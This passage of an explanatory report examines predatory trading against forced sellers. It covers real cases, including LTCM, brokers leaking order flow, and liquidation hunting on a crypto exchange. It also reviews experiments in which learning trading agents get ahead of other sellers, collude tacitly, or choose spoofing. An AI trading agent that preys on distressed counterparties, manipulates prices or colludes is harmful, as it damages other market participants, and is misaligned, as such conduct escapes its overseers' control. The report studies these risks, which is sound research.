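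Some of the obstacles would also make predation hard to learn. The July report says it is difficult to predict what these systems will do and to test them in markets where economic relationships change quickly. It also says firms may start to rely on AI for trading decisions if it outperforms older models in tests. By November, a new edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that AI agents had become more sophisticated and that recent incidents had shown how hard they are to control, both individually and in groups. It treated this mainly as a cyber and operational risk. Human approval may not remain a dependable check either. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes Breeden as saying that relying on a person to oversee every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic".

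A predatory strategy could also reach the market without an autonomous trader. Hall understands that firms already use deep learning to find trading signals, which they then build into more conventional algorithms. A firm might find this way that prices tend to overshoot after a pattern of heavy selling, and an engineer might write a rule to exploit it. The firm could then truthfully say in a survey that it had no autonomous trading agents. The engineer would at least have had a chance to ask why the signal worked, but might not have recognised the pattern as a forced sale.

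## What happened in real forced sales

A program can learn to prey on distressed traders only if doing so is profitable in real markets. Researchers have found several forced sales in which other traders traded ahead of the seller, and a series of large, unavoidable sales in which other traders mostly helped the seller. Researchers seldom know for certain who was in distress or who knew about it, so all of these results have other possible explanations.

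### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) opened in 1994 and did extremely well for four years. One of its bets was that the gap in yield between riskier bonds and US Treasury bonds would narrow. After Russia defaulted in August 1998, investors rushed into Treasuries and the gap widened. On September 2, LTCM's founder told investors in a confidential letter that the fund had lost 44% in August, and the news reached the press at once. Bear Stearns, which cleared the fund's futures trades, made at least two margin calls, on September 10 and 21. On September 23, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together fourteen financial institutions, and five days later LTCM received $3.625 billion of new private capital.

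LTCM was short Treasuries, so it was forced to buy. A predator would buy first and sell at a higher price. Business Week's allegations concerned Goldman Sachs and other firms that dealt with LTCM. Cai (2003), in *Was There Front Running During the LTCM Crisis?*, studied a different group, the floor traders in Chicago who traded Treasury bond futures for their own accounts.

Cai had records of more than five million trades from 1998. The records separate floor traders' own trades from those of outside customers, but use codes instead of names. To find LTCM, Cai looked for a clearing firm whose customers had bought heavily around the two margin calls. Only one firm, coded PI7, fitted.

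For every extra 100 contracts that PI7's customers bought in a given minute, the floor traders had bought about 15 extra one minute earlier and 9 extra two minutes earlier. For other firms' customers, both figures were about 3. In the first half of 1998, the floor traders had not bought ahead of PI7's customers and, if anything, had copied their trades a minute later.

The 301 floor traders who took the other side of PI7's orders traded ahead of them, but the 29 who carried out the orders did not. The 301 could have guessed that the orders were coming from what they saw and heard in the trading pit, without misusing a client's order. *Trader Exploitation of Order Flow Information During the LTCM Crisis* (Cai, 2009) calls this "anticipatory trading" instead of front running.

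It is less clear that LTCM paid more as a result. Between September 2 and the rescue, a purchase of 1,000 contracts by PI7's customers raised the price of a contract by about $16.00, compared with $13.20 for other customers. During the rest of 1998, the figures were about $6.50 and $11.50. Some of the increase before the rescue probably came from the general turmoil. *Price discovery in a market under stress* reports that trades moved Treasury prices more on stressful days that autumn, even after allowing for wider spreads and thinner order books. LTCM's urgency could explain why PI7's customers fared worse than others.

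The floor traders were also the main counterparties for customers in this market. A trader who had bought two minutes earlier had contracts to sell when LTCM's order arrived. The early purchases raised the price before LTCM bought, but the later sales may have held it down while LTCM was buying. Cai's evidence on timing doesn't show which effect was larger.

As a group, the 437 most active floor traders made modest profits in September. After the rescue, they bought ahead of PI7 even more heavily and then lost more than they had gained, including very large losses around October 7 to 9, when Treasury prices dropped. The traders who dealt with PI7 most often tended to do best before the rescue and worst after it.

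Cai concludes that the rescue made the strategy unprofitable because LTCM no longer had to buy at any price. The timing only partly supports this, because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates the day after the rescue and Treasury yields didn't reach their low until October 5. Whatever the cause, a program that had learned from September's profits would have lost money in October.

### Mutual funds that lose their investors

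Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, wrote that when a rival is in trouble, traders try to work out what it owns and start shorting those stocks. *Do Hedge Funds Profit From Mutual-Fund Distress?* (Chen, Hanson and colleagues, 2008) looked for signs of this in the American stock market between 1994 and 2006. A mutual fund has to pay investors who withdraw, and the typical stock fund held less than 4% of its assets in cash. Chen and colleagues therefore counted a fund as distressed in any month when it lost more than 4% of its assets to withdrawals. About 8% of funds were distressed in a typical month.

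Hedge funds that buy and short stocks earned about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more in months when this kind of distress was one standard deviation higher. Funds that traded mainly bonds or currencies did not benefit, which suggests that the extra profit came from the stock market.

The hedge funds made their profits at about the time of the withdrawals, which fits predation better than it fits helping the mutual funds by buying the shares they were selling. A buyer would have had to wait for its profit, since earlier research by Coval and Stafford found that prices took about 18 months to recover from such sales. But the withdrawals may not have caused the hedge funds' profits. If hedge funds were already short of stocks that did badly, the fall in those stocks would have earned them money and also driven investors out of the mutual funds that held them. Consistent with this, returns in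 one of the two hedge fund indexes were more closely related to the following month's withdrawals than to the current month's.

The evidence from individual stocks is more direct. Just before a quarter in which distressed funds sold a stock heavily, short sellers' positions in it were about 19% larger than normal for that stock. For an average stock, that means about 2.7% of the company's shares instead of 2.3%. Short selling started to rise three to six months before the sales and fell back afterwards. The effect was strongest in small companies and negligible in large ones.

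An approaching sale by a distressed fund was associated with more than three times as much short selling as an equally large sale by a healthy one. Short sellers and mutual funds acting on the same bad news would not easily explain that difference. The data don't identify the short sellers, though, so they may not have been the hedge funds whose returns rose.

Even if hedge funds profited, the money may not have come from the mutual funds. In Chen and colleagues' example, a mutual fund is about to sell 100 shares, which will lower the price from $100 to $98. A hedge fund shorts 50 shares first, at $99, and buys them back at $98 while the mutual fund is selling. The hedge fund makes $50, but the mutual fund gets $98 a share either way. The loss falls on other investors, who paid $99 for 50 shares that they could soon have bought for $98.

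Birch hurt Alder by waiting to buy back until Alder had finished selling. A mutual fund could also suffer if the early fall to $99 frightened more of its investors into leaving.

### Brokers who can see the sale

A broker can see a forced sale in progress long before it shows up in public data. In *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage*, Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2018) used records from a firm that analyzes institutions' trading costs to identify 385 "fire sales" between 1999 and 2014. In each, an investment firm sold at least ten stocks unusually fast for at least five days in a row. The average sale was worth $377 million.

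The researchers didn't observe withdrawals or margin calls, so they inferred distress from the selling itself. Prices fell by almost 1% relative to similar stocks over the first five days and recovered after about twenty days. A lasting fall would have suggested that the sellers had bad news.

Barbon and colleagues counted a broker as aware of a forced sale if it handled sell orders from the seller worth more than 2% of a stock's usual daily volume. The average seller used 29 brokers, of which fewer than two met this test. The researchers then checked whether each broker's other clients were buying or selling the same stock. Neither was noticeably more common at unaware brokers, but at aware brokers the balance shifted towards selling by 11 to 20 percentage points.

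The aware brokers' biggest clients were the most likely to sell. These clients earned about 0.25% more from their trades and paid their brokers higher commissions. The distressed firm's trading costs were about 40% higher when its orders went through an aware broker.

Barbon and colleagues checked whether shared bad news could explain their result, but it held when they excluded recessions, earnings announcements, changes in analysts' recommendations and stocks with negative press coverage. They also looked at 27 groups of mutual funds that lost many of their investors after a trading scandal in 2003. Those funds had to sell because of the scandal, whatever their managers thought of the stocks, and their brokers' other clients again sold the same stocks on the same days.

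This is the best statistical evidence of predation in ordinary forced sales, but it has gaps. Barbon and colleagues infer the leaks from trades and have no record of what any broker said. They also count a client's sale as predation whether or not the client bought the stock back, and other investors bought back within ten days only 30% to 42% of what they had sold. The 40% estimate also depends on how well the comparison adjusts for order size, because aware brokers handled large orders by definition and large orders usually cost more.

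The earlier estimate that a program would take 39 years to learn to prey on sellers assumed four suitable forced sales a year. Barbon and colleagues found about 24 a year among one data firm's clients, with an average of 22 stocks in each.

But the gain was small compared with ordinary price movements. Stocks fell 0.83% on average in five days, but a quarter fell more than 3%, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.2% if the changes follow a bell curve. If profits vary by the same amount, a program would need about 1,300 examples of each action to detect a gain of 0.25%, and more if stocks in the same sale move together. The whole sample contains about 8,500 examples. A program might find the pattern if it trained on many firms' records, but the pattern would probably be hard to find in a single firm's trades.

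### An oil fund that announces its trades

The United States Oil Fund tracks the price of oil by holding futures. Each month it has to sell the contract that is about to expire and buy the next one. This is called a roll, and the fund publishes the dates on its website. A trader told the Wall Street Journal that profiting from the rolls was "like taking candy from a baby". The fund isn't in distress, but a roll is otherwise much like a forced sale, because the fund can't put it off for long and its selling isn't a sign of bad news about oil.

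*Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2015) tested this claim on twelve rolls between March 2008 and February 2009, using regulatory data that identified the account behind every trade. Over the year, the fund's sales grew from 1% to 16% of the day's trading in the expiring contract.

Other traders made it easier to sell on roll days. The gap between the best buying and selling prices narrowed slightly, and buyers' bids near the best price rose from an average of 48 contracts to 53. About 10,500 accounts supplied liquidity in the expiring contract, compared with 9,700 on other days.

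Some accounts sold before the roll, but they bought from the fund on roll day. Bessembinder and colleagues estimate that the temporary effect of ordinary selling on the price of the expiring contract almost disappeared within a minute. In such a market, a sale on the previous day does little harm by the time the fund trades, and the trader who made it is ready to buy. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predators would sell alongside the fund on roll day, but Bessembinder and colleagues found no increase in accounts that did so.

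The fund still paid about 0.25% per roll, or 3% a year. On the $3.9 billion it held in February 2009, one roll would have cost almost $10 million. In the ten days or so before the roll, the contract the fund had to buy rose 0.18% relative to the one it had to sell. The difference reached 0.44% soon after the roll and then disappeared in the last five days before the old contract expired.

That pattern suggests the market was less resilient than the one-minute estimate implies. The effect of small orders had almost disappeared after a minute, but the effect of the roll seems to have lasted for days. Bessembinder and colleagues attribute part of the roll's effect to index investors who rolled their own positions soon afterwards.

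The 0.25% could be a fair fee for absorbing a very large trade, or it could include some profit from predation over several days. The study can't separate the two because the fund never rolled its position secretly for comparison. It also classifies each account by its net trading for the day, so a trader who sold in the morning and bought slightly more in the afternoon would count as a helper.

A large, predictable seller also attracts blame for price falls it didn't cause. When the price of American oil futures fell below zero in April 2020, several market commentators blamed the same fund's rolls. Fernandez-Perez, Fuertes and Miffre (2021), in *On the Negative Pricing of WTI Crude Oil Futures*, found that the fund's trading wasn't the cause and attributed the fall to wider conditions, including the collapse in demand during the pandemic and a surge in supply.

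### High-speed traders who change sides

A high-speed trading firm can help a seller and then trade against its interests later the same day. In *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, van Kervel and Menkveld (2017) studied how these firms respond when an institution splits a large order into many small ones. Their sample covers four large investors that traded Swedish stocks between 2011 and 2013, according to FindKnowDo's *Study Considers Effect of High-Frequency Trading on Large Institutional Orders*.

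At first, the high-speed firms took the other side of the orders, which reduced the institutions' trading costs. If an order lasted more than a few hours, the firms began trading in the same direction as the institution.

Van Kervel and Menkveld (2018) add that the high-speed firms ended up on the same side as the best-informed orders. This suggests that the firms were trying to avoid losses rather than prey on sellers. A firm that keeps buying from a persistent seller will eventually suspect that the seller knows something, and it then makes sense for the firm to sell too. The study doesn't identify distressed sellers, so it can't show whether high-speed firms treat them differently.

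High-speed firms might mistake a forced sale that lasts all day for an informed one and start selling too. If so, a distressed trader would do better to finish within a few hours or to convince others that it isn't selling on bad news. A learning trader could come to behave as these firms do without deciding whether to prey on anyone, since it would only have to learn to buy when selling has just begun and to sell when the selling persists.

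### Crypto positions that everyone can see

Hyperliquid is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on its own blockchain. Most of its trading is in perpetual futures, which let people bet on a price with borrowed money and have no expiry date. Anyone can look up an account's positions and the price at which the exchange will liquidate them, and a program can read this information and act on it within seconds. Traders can therefore see in advance who will be in distress and at what price, while the predators in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model learn who is in distress only when it happens.

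In March 2025, one account held a short position in bitcoin worth several hundred million dollars, at about 40 times leverage. A 2.5% price rise would have wiped out its initial collateral, and the exchange liquidates positions before that point. Another trader openly recruited people on social media to push the price up to the liquidation level. The price rose, but the short seller added collateral, avoided liquidation, and later closed the position at a profit of about $9 million. The public invitation is unusually clear evidence of predatory intent.

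Later that month, a trader shorted a few million dollars' worth of a little-known token called JELLY and then withdrew collateral, which left the exchange's liquidation fund with the position. Heavy buying drove up the token's price until the fund had a paper loss of more than $10 million. The exchange then delisted the contract and settled it at a price that spared the fund the loss. The public ledger documents the position and its transfer, but the claim that the same people planned the buying is a plausible inference.

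The crash of October 10, 2025 was far larger but provides less evidence about predation. It followed President Trump's threat of an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. CoinGlass, a data firm, counted more than $19 billion of liquidations across crypto exchanges within a day, over half of them on Hyperliquid. Both figures are rough because exchanges report liquidations in different ways. They measure how much traders had to sell or buy back, which doesn't show whether anyone preyed on them.

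One Hyperliquid account had shorted bitcoin and ether before the tariff announcement. Press reports put its profit at $150 million to $200 million. The trades are public, but the account's owner is only alleged to have known about the announcement beforehand. Even if that is true, the owner could have profited from the news without knowing about anyone's forced sale.

Hyperliquid also closed some profitable short positions that day without their owners' consent. When it can't find enough buyers for the positions it is liquidating, it matches them with profitable positions on the opposite side, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. This forces a predator with a short position to buy during the forced sale instead of waiting for a lower price. But it can also close a short position that a trader was using to hedge another investment, and that trader may then be in trouble too.

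Researchers could search the ledger for accounts that repeatedly sell just above large liquidation levels and buy back during the liquidations. But an account that seems predatory may be hedging a position on another exchange, where its trades are private.

### Why a rebound does not prove predation

A price that falls too far and then recovers fits Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, but temporary price impact can produce the same pattern without a predator. Computer-driven funds showed this pattern in August 2007. Pedersen found that a typical portfolio, scaled to a level of risk that would normally be modest, lost about 25% in four days and regained much of it over the next two trading days. He points out that this path closely resembles the model's. But some brokers estimated that these funds had cut their positions by about half in total. Selling on that scale could have caused the fall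 alone, and prices could have recovered because the selling stopped.

Buyers may also stay away without preying on anyone. *LTCM Redux?* (Kruttli, Monin and colleagues, 2021) used regulatory filings to study hedge funds during the 2020 shock to the Treasury market. The funds reduced the trades that normally keep related prices in line, and held more cash. A forced seller gets a worse price when such funds withdraw, and the price can recover when they return.

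The speed of the recovery doesn't show whether predators were involved either. Prices took about twenty days to recover in the fire sales that Barbon and colleagues studied, and about 18 months in those that Coval and Stafford studied. A slow recovery could mean that predators were in no hurry to buy back, or just that few investors had noticed the bargain.

Predation can also leave the lowest price unchanged, as in Chen and colleagues' example, so a researcher who looked only at that price would miss it.

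### Rivals, spare capital and secrecy

The table compares the cases. None of the studies measured how much spare capital the other traders had, so the column on spare capital lists only indirect signs of it.

| Case | Rivals | Signs of spare capital | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM, 1998 | Hundreds of floor traders | Market under stress | Many suspected it | Bought first, then often sold to customers |
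| Mutual funds, 1994–2006 | Unknown | None | Anyone who studied public data | Sold short in advance |
| Fire sales, 1999–2014 | Mainly a few favored clients | None | One or two brokers | Sold more often than they bought |
| Oil fund, 2008–2009 | Thousands of accounts | More accounts joined on roll days | Everyone | Sold early, then bought on the day |
| Swedish stocks, 2011–2013 | High-speed firms | None | Nobody at first | Helped, then joined the best-informed orders |
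| Bitcoin short, March 2025 | Anyone on the exchange | None | Everyone | Some tried to force a liquidation |

Sellers seem to do worst when only a few people know about the sale. When a broker knew about a sale, its favored clients had few rivals with the same information, whereas thousands of accounts competed to trade with the oil fund. This fits the models in which competition among informed traders protects the seller.

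Publicity doesn't always help, though. Traders knew about LTCM's position and the bitcoin short, and some tried to profit from each owner's weakness. The oil fund differed from both because it had made clear when it would trade, and anyone could estimate how much. Nobody outside LTCM knew how much it still had to buy, and Cai suggests that the floor traders kept buying after the rescue because they expected more purchases. The owner of the bitcoin short didn't have to trade at all unless others pushed the price high enough.

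Spare capital might explain much of the remaining difference. The oil fund traded in one of the world's busiest commodity markets, while the short selling ahead of mutual funds was strongest in the shares of small companies, which usually have fewer ready buyers. But those shares also recover more slowly from large trades, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scarce capital from that of low resilience.

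### The records that would settle it

A proper test for predatory trading would start with the seller's margin calls or withdrawal requests, since unusual selling is only an indirect sign of distress. It would also need every rival's trades, listed by account and timed to the second. These should include short positions and derivatives, because a firm that sells shares may be buying the same exposure elsewhere. Messages between lenders, brokers and their clients would show who knew about the sale and when. The rivals' risk limits would show whether they could have bought.

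Researchers would then have to estimate what the seller would have received if nobody had known it had to sell. They could compare funds that narrowly breached a margin requirement with similar funds that narrowly met it. It would be strong evidence of predation if solvent firms sold the assets the breaching funds held before the forced sales began, bought them back only after those sales ended, and left the funds with less money than ordinary price impact would explain. If the same firms mostly bought while the distressed funds were selling, and the funds received more as a result, the evidence would favor the view that solvent traders supply liquidity.

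## What learning traders have done in experiments

In a simulated market, researchers can see every trade, every position and when each trader runs out of money, which they can't see in real markets. Several groups have trained programs in simulated markets. Some programs learned to sell ahead of another seller, and one may have learned to profit from its own price impact. But no published experiment seems to have put a learning trader in a market with a distressed trader and let the learner sell, wait and buy back.

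### Two programs selling the same shares

The experiment most often linked to predation has two learning sellers. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2026) gave two programs 100 shares each to sell in ten steps, starting at $10 a share. Each share that either program sells permanently lowers the price by $0.001. A program that sells v shares in one step also receives $0.002 × v less per share, a temporary impact that affects only its own price.

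The programs use Double Deep Q-Learning, a version of the Q method in which neural networks estimate the value of each action. Each program is given the step number, its own remaining shares and the last price, but no information about the other program's shares. Its reward is the cash it receives. When it explores, it sells a random amount centred on an even split of its remaining shares across the remaining steps. After 5,000 practice sales, Lillo and Macrì switched off the learning and tested the pair in 2,500 more. They ran this procedure 20 times at each of three noise levels.

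Each program's cost is the $1,000 that its shares were worth at the starting price minus the cash it received. If both programs sell ten shares in every step, the price rule gives each a cost of $11.00 (ignoring the order of trades within a step). If one program keeps to that schedule, the other does best by selling about 24 shares in the first step and fewer in each later one, finishing after eight steps. The faster seller's cost then falls to $9.68, and the slower seller's rises to $13.40. The faster seller gains $1.32 by selling before the other program lowers the price, which is how Birch's strategy begins. The slower seller loses $2.40, and the $1.08 difference goes to whoever bought the shares.

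If both sell fast, neither gains an advantage and both pay more than $11.00. Lillo and Macrì therefore use a Nash equilibrium as their competitive benchmark, a pair of schedules in which neither program could do better by changing only its own. They call an outcome predatory if one program does better than the benchmark and the other does worse.

With almost no noise, both programs beat the benchmark in most runs, because they sold more evenly than expected under competition. At moderate noise, one program gained at the other's expense in about as many runs as both beat the benchmark. At the highest noise level, both beating the benchmark was again the most common outcome. In almost every run, one program sold faster than the other and had lower costs. Lillo and Macrì suggest that noise made the predatory pattern more pronounced, but the pattern didn't keep growing as noise increased, and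 with 20 runs at each level, a difference of a few runs could easily be chance.

These outcomes lack most of what makes Birch a predator. Neither program is in distress. Both have the same number of shares and the same deadline, so which one becomes the fast seller probably depends on luck in training. Neither can buy, so the fast seller can't pick up cheap shares at the end, and nothing would push the price back up.

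The slow sellers also don't seem to have learned very well. Under this price rule, the best reply to any fixed schedule of sales by a rival is to sell more at the start than at the end, so a program that sells slowly while its rival sells fast earns less than it could. The method can find a good reply when the rival's schedule is fixed. In a separate test, a program that trained against a rival following the benchmark schedule learned that schedule itself. But when two programs learn at the same time, each faces a rival whose schedule keeps changing.

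Training was much easier than it would be in a live market. The 5,000 practice sales would take 1,250 years at the rate assumed earlier, four suitable forced sales a year. The noise was also mild. At its highest level, the cost for a seller trading at an even pace had a standard deviation of only about $1.70, compared with the $1.32 gain from selling fast. A program would need about 13 episodes of each action to detect that gain, compared with the 78 estimated earlier.

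### Changing the benchmark, the exploration and the memory

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, repeated the experiment with three main changes. The programs traded simultaneously instead of one after the other, exploration no longer favoured selling evenly, and each program's temporary impact also lowered the price the other received.

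In ten runs, the programs stayed close to the competitive benchmark and showed no stable pattern of both beating it. Because Koulouris and Campajola made all three changes together, this result doesn't show which one mattered. They also used almost no noise, so they didn't retest the moderate level at which one program often gained at the other's expense.

The programs mostly ignored the price and sold according to the time and the number of shares left. Koulouris and Campajola redesigned the network to make the price harder to ignore, but this changed little. Giving the programs a memory of earlier prices and their own earlier trades from the same sale did make a difference, and many runs then ended with both beating the benchmark. They sold more slowly than competition predicts, but faster than was best for the pair. Training them for up to 60,000 practice sales didn't close that gap.

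A trader can learn more about a rival from the price history than from the current price alone, because different sequences of trades can lead to the same price. In this experiment both programs always had shares to sell, so both could gain by selling more slowly. A solvent trader does not share that interest with a distressed one, and might use the price history to detect the forced sale.

The follow-up also casts doubt on how many of the original runs were predatory. Koulouris and Campajola show that the benchmark formula Lillo and Macrì used applies to a market where each trader's temporary impact also raises the other's costs. Under the price rule Lillo and Macrì describe, competing traders should sell faster than the formula implies. With the numbers above, each trader's cost is $11.22 under the original benchmark and $11.47 under the corrected one.

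A small difference in speed is enough to put the slower seller's cost between the two benchmarks. Suppose one program sells 10.9 shares in the first step and gradually slows to 9.1 in the last, while the other does the reverse. The first program's cost is $10.68 and the second's is $11.34. The faster program has preyed on the slower one by the original benchmark, but by the corrected benchmark both have done better than they would under competition. The faster seller does better than the slower one either way, but some of the runs that Lillo and Macrì describe as predatory may not have left the slower seller worse off than under competition.

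### One learner and one predictable seller

An older experiment is closer to Birch's position in one respect, because the other seller follows a fixed schedule. Bao and Liu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis*, gave a learning trader 500,000 shares worth $25 million and 60 days to sell them. On its own, it learned to finish in about 20 days. When Bao and Liu added a rival that sold the same total in equal daily amounts, the learner sold everything within the first two days and left the rival to sell at the lower price.

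The learner could see only recent price changes, its own remaining shares and the number of trades left, not how many shares the rival held. This result is the clearest experimental evidence that a program can learn to get ahead of a predictable seller without being told to. But the learner also had to sell its own shares and couldn't buy, so it may have been escaping the rival's price impact more than exploiting it. Bao and Liu show only one learned schedule, and the best cost their programs achieved was about 20% above the theoretical minimum, so the exact speed deserves little weight.

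They also tried a reward that set two learners against each other. Whichever trader was doing worse had the other's reward subtracted from its own. Total costs roughly doubled, and one of the traders learned to sell everything on the first day. Both ended up worse off than when they tried only to reduce their own costs, whereas a predator in the economic models comes out ahead.

A more recent experiment gave the learner better information. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) trained an agent to act as a market maker, a firm that earns money by continually offering to buy and sell. The agent traded in a simulated order book where orders trigger further orders and part of a large order's effect on the price fades afterwards. Another trader bought or sold one share a second, about 5% of normal volume. The market maker received a signal showing whether this trader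 was buying, selling or inactive, so it knew almost as much as Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predators do.

After 140 episodes of training, the market maker held a median of four shares during the other trader's sales, six during that trader's purchases, and none when no large order was under way. Holding shares during purchases is what a trader expecting the price to rise would do. During a sale, however, a predator would have used the signal to sell before and alongside the other trader. Jafree and colleagues conclude that the market maker learned to profit from the price movements that large orders cause, but that its higher profits didn't necessarily make those orders significantly more expensive.

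The market maker may have held shares during a sale because it was supplying liquidity to the seller. It may also not have finished learning, since the shares would lose value as the sale continued. It couldn't have sold aggressively alongside the other trader, because it could place and cancel orders only at the best current prices and couldn't sell immediately to existing bidders.

Market makers also have a defensive reason to learn about large sales. An earlier version of the program, which had never trained against large orders, lost heavily when the other trader's volume was almost twice the rest of the market's. A program that learned to stop buying in those conditions would leave the seller with fewer buyers, even if it never sold ahead of anyone. High-speed firms in the Swedish stock market may have changed sides for a similar reason.

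### Profiting from one's own trades

Tsaknaki and colleagues asked whether a program could profit from its own price impact in a market with no victim or rival. The program traded over 21 steps and had to start and finish with no shares. They assumed that a trade's permanent impact hardly increases with its size, so a trade 20 times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as far. Many small purchases therefore raise the price much more than one large sale of the same total size lowers it.

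The program learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. After 500 practice episodes, Tsaknaki and colleagues tested it in 1,000 new ones at three levels of volatility:

| Volatility | Program's average profit | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 0.003 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | No |

The highest level, 0.0168, is the realistic one because it was derived from Microsoft's share price. The program's two clear successes came at 12% and 18% of that level. At the highest level, even strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market failed the same statistical test, so the program's failure there was partly due to too few tests. If the average and spread of its profits had stayed the same, it would have taken about 6,200 tests to distinguish them from noise.

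The reward makes the result harder to interpret. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' formula, the program gains reward as soon as it buys and loses reward for the closing sale only at the end, when rewards count for slightly less. The formula could therefore have favored buying first even if the program's trades hadn't moved the price. When they reversed the sign of the price term, the program sold first instead. Buying first and selling first are equally profitable in this market, so the reward may only have determined which one the program chose, or it may have produced the whole pattern.

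If the program did learn from its price impact, it carried out the kind of long, initially unprofitable run of trades that Birch would need to push Alder into a margin call. That doesn't show that a program would detect another trader's distress, because no other trader in the experiment was in distress.

Earlier work left even less for the program to discover. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave a learning trader a menu of actions that already included spoofing, the placing of large orders with no intention of carrying them out, and studied whether manipulation would be the best choice. A program that picks manipulation from a menu has learned that it is profitable but hasn't come up with the tactic itself.

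### Would learning predators collude?

The predators in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model do more damage if they collude, but each then has to resist buying back early.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) found that learning traders can restrain themselves in a similar way without communicating. The traders have information about an asset's value and meet repeatedly in a market with noise from other people's orders. When one trades heavily on this information, the price moves against all of them. Using simple Q-learning and a memory of only the previous period, the traders learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, and made more money.

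When noise was low and prices didn't fully reflect the asset's value, the traders learned to punish one another. A large price deviation set off a burst of aggressive trading that reduced everyone's profits, and the threat of this discouraged each trader from trading harder.

In other conditions, the same restraint came from a flaw in how the traders learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a trader tries a large order and random orders from others happen to move the price against it. Its estimate for large orders drops, so it rarely tries one again and has little chance to correct the estimate. If the random orders help it instead, it keeps placing large orders until its estimate is roughly accurate. Only the estimates that are too low persist, which makes the traders too cautious.

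The main objection is that such traders have explored too little and aren't colluding. Lillo and Macrì cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, who found that simple Q-learners reached cartel-like outcomes when they stopped exploring too soon, while more sophisticated programs didn't. Members of a cartel punish anyone who competes harder, so a trader that holds back when nobody would punish it is making a mistake rather than colluding.

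Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade harder for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. The Q-learners in their trading market had moved 86% of the way from competition to a full cartel, yet the rival didn't react. The trader forced to trade harder gained 23% of a normal period's competitive profit. Learners that cared only about the current period held back even more, although the threat of later punishment couldn't have influenced them. This restraint disappeared when the learners also updated their estimates for actions they hadn't taken.

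This is strong evidence for the objection in that market. It doesn't rule out punishment in other markets, because Dou and colleagues expect punishment only where noise is low and prices are inefficient. In Tran and Yu's least noisy trading market, the rival responded, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. In a separate game where firms set prices, Q-learners punished price cuts strongly enough to deter them.

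Forced sales make it hard for programs to learn to punish each other, because prices are often turbulent and the same predators may not meet again for months. The learning flaw is more likely to matter, but it could help or hurt the seller. A program that loses money on an early buy-back may stop trying it, and the price then stays low for longer, much as it would under collusion. A program that loses money on an early sale may stop preying altogether. Better exploration should therefore make predators compete more, but it should also lead more programs to discover predation where it is profitable.

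### Language models and the missing seller

In Tran and Yu's experiments, what language models learned depended heavily on what they happened to try. Tran and Yu trained small models by reinforcement learning to set prices against a rival that kept undercutting them. The models learned to match the rival's price cuts. None learned to start a price war, which would have deterred the rival and been profitable, because they rarely tried one. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models learned to use them, but in three of four runs only in situations like those in which they had practised.

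A learning program faces a similar problem in discovering how to push a healthy fund into a margin call. A firm could make the strategy easier to discover by including the necessary trades in its stress tests, but the program might then repeat it only in markets much like the test.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates a crash with an outside cause, in which prices fall by 9.2%. When 400 agents running on a DeepSeek language model took part, prices fell by 12.9%, even though trading paused twice in each run. The deeper fall could easily cause margin calls in a real market. But agents that follow the same model's decisions tend to sell together, which resembles a panic more than an attack. The result also doesn't show that the agents profited from anyone's need to sell.

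None of these experiments includes a trader with a margin requirement whose forced sale a learner could exploit or cause. They test parts of the problem separately. Bao and Liu's learner traded ahead of a predictable seller, Tsaknaki and colleagues' program made round trips, and Jafree and colleagues' market maker knew about a large sale in advance. Combining these parts in one experiment wouldn't require new methods.

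### An experiment that would test predation

A good test would begin with a market in which economists already know the best strategy, such as the one in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. The learner should be able to buy, sell and sell short up to a position limit, and its reward should be its trading profit. Its exploration shouldn't favour the expected answer. The table shows the model's predictions for four versions of the market, using the examples from earlier sections.

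| Solvent traders | Capacity already filled | What they should do | Seller's receipts compared with a secret sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Sell everything, then buy back | 32 lower |
| 2 | 80% | Sell some, then buy back before the seller finishes | 6.2 lower |
| 18 | 80% | Sell briefly, then buy back | 0.7 higher |
| 2 | 40% | Buy from the start | 28 higher |

The first, second and fourth markets each have one distressed trader, and the third has nine. Researchers could start with a single learner and have the other solvent traders follow the model's strategies. A learner that sold early in the first market and bought from the start in the fourth would have learned when predation is profitable. One that sold early in all four might only have learned to sell when the price is falling.

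The next step would be to let all the solvent traders learn at once. If two learners at 80% of capacity pushed the price down to 100 instead of 110, they would be acting like colluding predators. Researchers could then apply Tran and Yu's method by forcing one of them to buy back early and seeing whether the other punished it.

Researchers should run each test episode twice with the same random price movements, once with the learner trading and once with it inactive. The difference in the seller's receipts would show how much the learner helped or harmed the seller. They would also need a control market where nobody has to sell. A learner that still sold early and bought back in that market would be responding to something other than a forced sale, such as a quirk in its reward.

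In the design so far, the learner would know who was in distress. In a harder version, it would see only prices and its own trades, and only one in four similar-looking price falls would involve a forced seller. The model's equilibrium does not apply when positions are hidden, but researchers could hold the other traders' strategies fixed and calculate the best reply using the same limited information. They should also raise the noise to about three times the predator's average gain, as in the earlier estimate, and record how many training episodes the program needs. This would show whether a firm could plausibly train such a program on live trades or would need a simulator.

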